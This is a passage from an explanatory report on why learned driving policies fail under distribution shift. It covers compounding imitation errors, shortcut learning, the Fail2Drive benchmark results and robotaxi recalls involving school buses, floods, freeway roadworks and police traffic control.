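until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. This factor doubles about every 14 steps. It reaches about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

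Small errors can grow even in a system that is stable on its own, where the effect of any nudge soon fades, because the learned policy itself makes the system unstable. As an analogy, two vans might respond differently to the steering wheel, each with a driver who has adapted to it. If the recordings of their driving don't reveal which van they came from, the learner may copy steering that steadies one van but makes the other swerve more and more. Keeping the wheel still would be safe in both vans, but the learner wouldn't be copying either driver.

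This result also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and that it produces a smooth policy that looks only at the current state and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable to begin with, like a broom balanced on a fingertip, errors can grow exponentially for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings. However, even plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

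The main difference between the 2024 and 2025 results is therefore whether the learner can match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues' theory applies better to a policy that picks from a fixed list of actions than to one that outputs a steering angle. Engineers can divide the steering range into a fixed list of angles, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially. Human drivers also don't fit the assumptions about the expert well, since they react differently to identical scenes and notice things the car's sensors miss.

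The exponential result is a worst case, though, and doesn't predict how a typical robot will behave. Foster and colleagues also tested cloning on a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and found that its relative performance didn't get worse on longer runs.

### Disturbing the data and committing to several actions

Long before this dispute, Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reported that plain cloning could not handle complex driving situations, even with 30 million examples and a separate perception system preparing the input. The researchers added perturbed driving to the training data, along with penalties for undesirable events and an incentive to make progress. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. The method resembles Pomerleau's use of shifted images, but it also penalizes the policy directly for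 bad outcomes.

Robot developers now often use action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before using its sensors again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain that this can help because a learned policy's frequent corrections can destabilise the system. If the system is stable without these corrections, small errors fade while the policy carries out a chunk. Many robot arms meet this condition because a simple low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards its commanded position.

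Simchowitz and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation of one of their hard problems. Errors grew quickly under plain cloning and more slowly under a diffusion policy, which generates actions the way image generators produce pictures. Executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the errors further. Sending no commands at all caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

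Chunking doesn't fix a system that is unstable without constant control, and a policy can't react to a child who runs into the road until the current chunk ends. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data also include the expert's recoveries. They proved that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially without asking the expert anything further. In a simulated running task, it worked about as well as interactive methods. On a public road, though, engineers can disturb a car's steering only slightly.

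### Learning from the policy's own crashes

Closed-loop reinforcement learning directly addresses self-induced shift by training the policy in the states its own behaviour produces. A simulated car learns to return to its lane after drifting out, much as a walking robot learns to recover from a slip, without anyone having to label the correction.

In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other cars, which provides traffic without recordings of human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) cites GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies.

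Reproducing that success has been difficult. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies built on GIGAFLOW's ideas and trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to use them in real traffic. In purpose-built tests, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. But they did worse than GIGAFLOW on two public driving benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, relied too much on other cars to cooperate, and collected reward at traffic-light stop lines in a way the designers didn't intend.

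Copies of one policy can also develop conventions that human drivers don't share. For example, they might all let the faster car go first, which would work among themselves but not with a human driver. *SPACeR* treats this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and rewards the policy for driving as a model of human traffic would.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often such policies caused collisions in simulated traffic:

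| Training maps | Human demonstrations | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 42.8% |
| 100 | none | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | none | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | none | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | none | 3.8% |

Half an hour of human driving helped a lot when maps were scarce, and three hours helped less. More maps helped much more, at least up to 10,000. The policies with only ten maps presumably had plenty of practice correcting their own errors on those streets, but this didn't prepare them for other streets.

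### What practice at recovery leaves out

These remedies train the controller on variations of situations that somebody has recorded or built. A shifted image shows the same road from a different position, and added noise makes an expert correct the car's path in the same traffic. In self-play, cars learn to obey a flagger only if a programmer puts one in the simulator and rewards them for obeying. In DAgger, the expert labels whatever the policy encounters, so the policy can learn what a new scene means if one turns up during training. But the expert has to be available when it does, and most kinds of rare scene won't occur during that time.

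A car trained with these methods could therefore correct a small drift by steering back to the centre of a lane that road workers had just closed.

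## What do driving models learn in place of general concepts?

Driving models can learn simple cues in place of general concepts such as "this space isn't free", which would keep them out of a closed lane. Training only pushes a model to produce the right actions for the examples in its data, and a simple cue is often enough for that. If every closed lane in the data has a row of cones, for example, the model can learn to change lanes whenever it detects cones. In simulated tests, leading driving models rely heavily on cues like this. They often fail when the cue is missing, and some also react to it when it appears somewhere harmless.

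### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data resembling the training data but fails on systematically different data. Researchers usually split their data at random, train a network on one part and test it on the rest. Any cue that works in one part also works in the other, so a high test score can't show whether the network has learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

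In one demonstration, a simple network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so nothing showed that the network should use shape rather than position. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

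This also happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts because they tend to contain the same coincidences. Most cows will be standing on grass whether a dataset has a thousand photographs or a million. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would help more, because it would break the link between cows and grass.

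A shortcut can turn covariate shift into concept shift because it leaves out context, as a close crop of a person with a raised hand does. For example, suppose a model has learned to change lanes for cones. On a street where workers have stacked their cones on the pavement, the model's only cue is still present, but the correct action is different.

### Braking because the brake light is on

In imitation learning, a policy can also mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about two policies trained on the same drives. The first gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. The first policy learns to brake when the lamp is already on, while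 the second has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

A hypothetical example shows why a policy can learn to rely on the lamp. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes once, for 30 frames in a row. The lamp appears in the image one frame after braking starts and disappears one frame after it ends. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is wrong in two frames and right in 99.8% of them. A policy that tries to recognise pedestrians would probably make more mistakes.

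More recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a human brakes in those too and the lamp still comes on. On the road, the lamp lights up only if the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the lamp is lit, so it never starts braking. This is a form of self-induced shift, but the policy can fail at the first pedestrian it meets, without a small error having to grow first.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simple control tasks and video games. In the games, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, policies that could see the number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings not used in training, but played worse.

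The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path did better on demonstrations not used in training than one that didn't. But when the policies drove, the one with the path averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, while the one without it averaged 1.3 interventions and 3.4 collisions. This is weaker evidence than the other game experiments because the collision counts varied a lot between runs and the experiment wasn't designed to find the cause.

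Hiding the lamp is easy once somebody has noticed it. Hiding the car's recent past does more harm, because a driver needs to remember the cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs. They then tested the subsets, either by letting the policy act and scoring the result or by asking an expert about the cases where the resulting actions differed most. This needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger. But n separate inputs have 2^n subsets, and someone still has to run the policy or consult an expert.

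*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the narrower case where the misleading cue is the previous action, with a method that needs only recordings. Researchers were still working on causal confusion in 2025, when *GABRIL* used records of where people look to direct a policy's attention to what matters.

*Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) reports that models given a target point on the route ahead learn a shortcut that helps them recover from steering errors.

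### What one planner learned about roadworks

Finding shortcuts in a camera-based model is difficult because researchers can't easily move one cone in an image without changing anything else. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) avoided this problem in *PlanT 2.0* with a planner that doesn't use camera images. The planner drives in CARLA, a simulator widely used in driving research, and receives a simple road map and a list of each object's type, position, size, orientation and speed. The researchers could therefore change one entry in the list and see how the planned path changed.

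PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a program that follows hand-written rules and has access to the simulator's exact information. It did very well on the usual tests, with a driving score of 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a popular set of short CARLA routes.

When researchers moved some roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the driving model PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around them. When they put the roadworks back and removed only the cones, it planned a path straight into the large warning sign. The model had learned to react to the cones, wherever they were, and to ignore the sign.

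PlanT 2.0 had also learned to use the car's own angle as a cue to go. PDM-Lite, the expert it learned from, pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the training data a car at an angle nearly always had a clear road ahead. When the researchers turned the car by hand while traffic was approaching, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees. The angle is much like the brake lamp, because it results from the expert's decision but PlanT 2.0 treats it as a reason for that decision.

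Another failure came from how predictable the CARLA simulator is. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the model. The arrangement of parked cars is always recognisable, so PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before the car had moved. But the simulator uses the model's speed to decide when the parked car should pull out, so slowing down early delayed it. The model was then less than six metres from a car that hadn't moved yet, which never happened in training, and it planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

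Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the data for most of these failures. CARLA has few kinds of obstacle, and PDM-Lite passes them in nearly the same way every time. For example, PlanT 2.0 had memorised the path for changing lanes. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, the model didn't steer sharply enough to miss it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The same team then built *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark that measures such failures in complete drives. They point out that CARLA benchmarks usually test models on the scenarios they trained on, so a high score may reflect memorisation. Fail2Drive has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and traffic, but one is an ordinary CARLA route and the other adds a single change that CARLA's standard scenarios don't include.

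A model might fail on an unfamiliar route just because the road is narrow or the traffic is heavy. In this paired design, if the model fails with the change but succeeds on the same road without it, the change probably caused the failure.

The changes come from 17 new classes of scenario in four categories:

- Robustness: something appears that the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
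- Visual change, steering: the car has to go around an unfamiliar obstacle, a car parked at an odd angle, or roadworks with parts missing.
- Visual change, braking: the car has to slow down or stop for something that looks or behaves differently, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, a stop sign partly covered in snow, or a car ahead that brakes without brake lights.
- Behaviour: the car has to do something it rarely or never did in training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or following people who are walking in its lane.

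Fail2Drive's main measures are the success rate and the driving score, which CARLA calculates from how much of the route the car completes, with deductions for collisions and other infractions. The generalisation gap is the relative change between the familiar and shifted versions:

gap = (shifted score − familiar score) / familiar score

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model with one front camera, succeeded on 79.3% of familiar routes and 55.0% of shifted ones. Its gap is therefore

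(55.0 − 79.3) / 79.3 = −0.306

or a fall of 30.6%. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, running each three times, and found an average fall in success rate of 22.8%.

A relative measure can make weak models look better than they are. Orion had the smallest fall, 11.5%, but it succeeded on only 52% of familiar routes, so it had less performance to lose. The more detailed analysis therefore covers the four strongest models: SimLingo, PlanT 2.0, HiP-AD (which uses six cameras) and TransFuser++ (which combines a camera with laser measurements). It uses the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either of them is low.

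| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Visual change, braking | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Visual change, steering | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

### What carried over and what didn't

The models often slowed down for things they had never seen. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ tended to brake for deer and zebras, whose long legs look a little like a person's, but often missed or misclassified pigs and crocodiles. Three of the four models handled the altered stop signs well. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

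The models were much worse at steering around unfamiliar obstacles. On routes with new kinds of obstacles, TransFuser++ had a harmonic mean of about 23 out of 100, and the other three models scored about 12 or less. Many of these objects came from the same collection as CARLA's usual obstacles, so an unfamiliar visual style can't explain the low scores.

Roadworks provide the clearest evidence of shortcuts, because the researchers removed individual cues. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ had therefore come to depend on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones, although both were trained to avoid the same roadworks. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would have been.

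In one class of scenario in the behavioural category, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. Scores fell by 27% for TransFuser++ and 70% for PlanT 2.0. Every obstacle in the training data had left room to pass, so the models had never seen an expert wait for one to go away.

A related scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All the models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the picture and correctly identified a car in it. The models apparently also failed in the fifth case, where the wall was plain brick, so mistaking a picture for a real road doesn't seem to explain all the failures. SimLingo changed lanes to avoid the brick wall, as it would for an ordinary obstacle, and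 crashed into another part of it.

SimLingo also did badly when people were walking along the road in front of it. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It often slowed down, but its written commentary described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language in its training data.

### Is perception to blame?

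PlanT 2.0 makes it possible to separate perception from decision, because the simulator gives it the exact positions of the objects on its list. It has no camera, so the picture on the wall can't affect it. Yet it scored 0 on the wall and had the largest drop of the four models on fully blocked roads. If a planner has a truck's correct position and still plans to drive into it, the fault lies in how it turns positions into actions.

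PlanT 2.0's developers included pedestrians on the object list only while they were moving, and static objects only from construction scenes. If Fail2Drive used the same filter, the planner might never have received hay bales as input, and pedestrians would have been dropped from its input when they stopped. Some of its failures could then be due to missing information.

Objects missing from the planner's input can't explain all of these cases. Trucks and vans count as vehicles, which are always on the input list. The mailbox must also have reached the planner, since the planner swerved to avoid it. The roadworks experiments are the best evidence, because PlanT 2.0 was designed to receive construction objects and still did not respond to the warning sign when the cones were gone.

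TransFuser++, which processes real sensor data, made a similar mistake. On one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. In other cases its perception failed. It sometimes detected no object where the laser data clearly showed one, and it tended to report that badly parked cars were parked at CARLA's usual angle, although it sometimes avoided them anyway. Better perception would prevent some of these failures, but not those in which the model detects the obstacle and drives on.

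### How far does the result reach?

The 53.6% fall in the behavioural category probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In three of its four classes (the blocked road, the wall and the people walking in the lane), the familiar version of the route has no special event, so the unfamiliar version is also harder. A fairer comparison for the blocked road might be a familiar situation in which the car also has to stop and wait. The missing cones and the oddly parked cars don't have this problem, because the car has to avoid something in both versions.

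The results for single scenarios also come from few routes. The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, and the wall appears in only five. A fall from 100 to 0 on so few routes is still informative, but the exact percentage for any one class could easily change with different routes.

One driver, the rule-based program PDMLite-F2D, did almost as well on shifted routes (95.3% success) as on familiar ones (97.0%). Its result shows that the routes are solvable, so the learned models didn't fail because success was impossible. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program specifically to handle the new scenarios, and it receives exact information from the simulator, so the result isn't evidence that hand-written rules generalise better than learned policies. Testing that would require a rule-based driver whose programmers hadn't seen the scenarios.

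The simulator is the hardest limitation to assess. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and its standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects. A company's recordings of real streets will include roadworks with and without signs, and with cones in many different places, so models trained on them are less likely to depend on one layout. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads, though a model trained on real streets could do badly in CARLA just because the simulated images look artificial.

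Too little data is probably not the whole problem. The Bench2Drive training set contains more than 13,000 expert drives, according to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026). If the roadworks in them always have the same layout, more drives of the same kind will strengthen a model's reliance on that layout.

Evidence from real roads can't easily settle the question, because nobody can record the same traffic twice with only the cones removed. KITScenes LongTail has real recordings of rare scenes, and robotaxis have misread real construction zones, but neither includes a matched drive that would isolate the cause. Fail2Drive is good evidence that today's training methods can produce models that score well without a general concept of an obstacle, but weaker evidence about how often commercial cars have the same fault.

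### Later results on the same routes

The best of the newer models succeed more often on both versions of the routes, but the gap remains. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, report these success rates for their own system and several others:

| Model | Familiar routes | Shifted routes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% |
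| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |

SimLingo normally writes a short text about the scene before it acts. Ling and colleagues found that on Bench2Drive this text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They developed BLUE, which adds a small network that decides, moment by moment, whether SimLingo should write anything. BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate by between four and five percentage points on both familiar and shifted routes, so the gap between them hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because BLUE doesn't change SimLingo's own parameters, and so doesn't change whatever SimLingo has learned about cones and obstacles.

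TransFuser v6 changes the training more deeply. *LEAD* describes how its developers reduced the mismatches between the expert that demonstrates the driving and the model that learns from it. Its success rate on the shifted routes is nearly ten percentage points higher than that of TransFuser++. Its success rate on the familiar routes improved even more, so the relative gap between familiar and shifted routes is slightly larger than for TransFuser++.

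BridgeDrive has the highest success rate in the table on both kinds of route. It succeeded on 75.0% of shifted routes, compared with 61.1% for the best of the seven models first tested. But a single unfamiliar change made BridgeDrive five times as likely to fail, raising its failure rate from 5% on familiar routes to 25% on shifted ones. SimLingo's failure rate roughly doubled, from 20.7% to 45.0%.

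## Which situations have robotaxis misread, and how safe are they overall?

Robotaxis have misread stopped school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. They still seem to crash much less often than human drivers on city streets, although most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi market. Both can be true because most crashes happen in ordinary traffic and most misreadings don't end in one.

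We can't isolate the cause of an incident on a real road the way Fail2Drive does with paired routes, but official documents sometimes describe what the software detected and why the car then moved. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. Because the company writes the report, the report is good evidence of a fault the company admits to, but weaker evidence that this fault explains everything that happened.

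### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in that time.

The software first classified her as a vehicle and then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety practices.

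In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. According to Cruise's recall report, the software then mistook the collision for a side impact. Clearing the road makes sense after a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars.

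Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian. Cruise's software detected a collision but misclassified it, and the car's response would have been reasonable if the classification had been correct.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

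NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how this happened. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, its software could conclude that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then start moving to get out of the way. This could well be the right response to a city bus trying to pull out.

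The feature already existed, but the error appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known error came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then passed its extended stop arm.

This case complicates the usual argument for modular systems, that engineers can replace one part without re-examining the whole car. The update probably changed the predictions that Waymo's feature for giving way received in the same streets, which would be a distribution shift inside the software. The report doesn't describe how Waymo's components fit together, so this is an interpretation, but it matches the sequence of events.

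Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The cars no longer prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The correction doesn't seem to have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the update. Austin school authorities had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

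Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and someone to penalize it. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA will need to count the violations themselves and compare them with the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

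The fault may not have been the only cause. According to Waymo's own report, its engineers found the fault while investigating an increased rate of cars passing school buses, so the earlier rate presumably wasn't zero. The 12 citations also cover only the errors that Waymo attributed to this fault.

### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed and drove into it. The incident happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

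The software had already identified the water as a possible hazard but gave it too little weight, so better detection alone wouldn't have solved this problem. Slowing down is a sensible response to many possible hazards, such as a plastic bag that might contain something hard, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still float or stall.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) with weather restrictions and map changes that kept cars away from fast roads likely to flood. The official chronology starts with the incident on 20 April, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

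Despite the restrictions, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such ODD limits depend on predicting where the water will be, so a car that reaches an unpredicted flood still has to stop.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Freeway roadworks soon became its most persistent problem. A closed freeway lane can look much like an open one apart from a sign, some cones and a few parked machines, and cars approach it at high speed.

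NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

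The report attributes the May incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car might, for example, move into the closed lane to avoid a slow lorry. The report doesn't say which reason applied to which car.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area. His account suggests that a person could see several cues at once, though it can't show why the car accelerated.

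Waymo stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June it installed an update that improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving started to return on 25 June, but not yet in the Bay Area. On 30 July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that freeway service there would resume within days.

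Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, had already argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asked whether a move towards end-to-end learning had made faults harder to repair. The recall reports don't show whether it had, because they don't describe the network or its training. The cars may have learned shortcuts like those that Gerstenecker and colleagues found in PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++, but other faults could also produce the symptom described in the reports.

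Events in the autumn strengthened Koopman's doubts about validation. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), Waymo then changed its operating limits so that its cars would meet fewer closures, but three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks. Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

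California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company still tests on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its fixes work.

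A new recall followed on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, Waymo was still developing the repair. Until it is ready, the remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

### Police officers in charge of the road

The second incident behind California's ban happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, during a Highway Patrol traffic break rather than at roadworks. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, so that someone can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake the police cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

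Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one after moving to California. He found it confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. His reaction is a good example of situational understanding in an unfamiliar scene, because he could tell that the police were controlling the traffic even though he didn't know the purpose of the manoeuvre.

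The June update might not have helped here. According to the recall report, it improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an otherwise normal road. Waymo may also have made improvements that the report doesn't describe.

Waymo's other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. An officer's signal outranks a traffic light, as described earlier, and in this case the car followed the officer at first. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that something then blocked the view of the officer and that a collision followed.

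AutoSpies, a less reliable outlet, gives a fuller account in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On 8 May 2026, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* seems to describe the same crash. It lists the location as Austin and the speed as 8 mph, with no reported injuries, but the published version omits the exact date.

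A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still applied. The car needed to keep following an instruction after the person who gave it had disappeared from view, even if the junction was empty. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

### Tesla

Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it has far more driverless cars on the road than its American competitors. Other companies' systems misread traffic too. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, in about 2.9 million vehicles. Drivers using that system must watch the road and remain responsible.

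The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In some complaints, the car stopped but set off before the light turned green, which resembles the school-bus failure and could be a wrong decision about a correctly detected light. In others, the screen displayed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests a perception error.

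An earlier NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024 after four crashes, concerns driving in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of the crashes, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. Poor visibility is a clear candidate for covariate shift, because a car should respond to a pedestrian in glare the same way it responds to one in plain view.

These were reasons to open investigations, so they can't establish how often the system fails or why. They are also hard to compare with Waymo's cases, because a Tesla driver may correct many errors before anybody reports them. There is less data on Tesla's driverless cars. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

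### Three kinds of misreading

The cases with a published explanation can be sorted by where the error arose. The entries under "What it inferred" are partly interpretation, especially for the flood and the hand signal.

| Case | What the system detected | What it inferred | What the car did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | An object in the road | A vehicle, a bicycle or something else | Drove on until it was too late | Not recognised |
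| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Not the meaning of the closure signs | The ramp was open | Drove past the signs | Not recognised |
| Waymo, Bay Area roadworks, May 2026 | Cones, and perhaps the construction zone | The lane was open, or safer than staying put | Drove between the cones | Not recognised, wrongly ranked, or both |
| Waymo, San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowing down was enough | Drove in slowly | Recognised but wrongly ranked |
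| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | A collision | Something had hit the side of the car | Pulled over, dragging a pedestrian | Recognised but wrongly explained |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | A stopped school bus | The car was in the bus's way | Set off too early | Recognised but wrongly explained |
| Waymo, hand signals, May 2026 | An officer's order to stop | An empty junction was safe to enter | Moved off while the officer was hidden | Recognised but wrongly explained |

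The table leaves out the traffic break and Waymo's closed-lane incidents of October and November because their causes aren't clear from the public accounts. The Tesla reports are too varied for a single row.

Better sensors would help mainly in the first group, and only partly there. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not classify her consistently or account for people crossing roads wherever they like.

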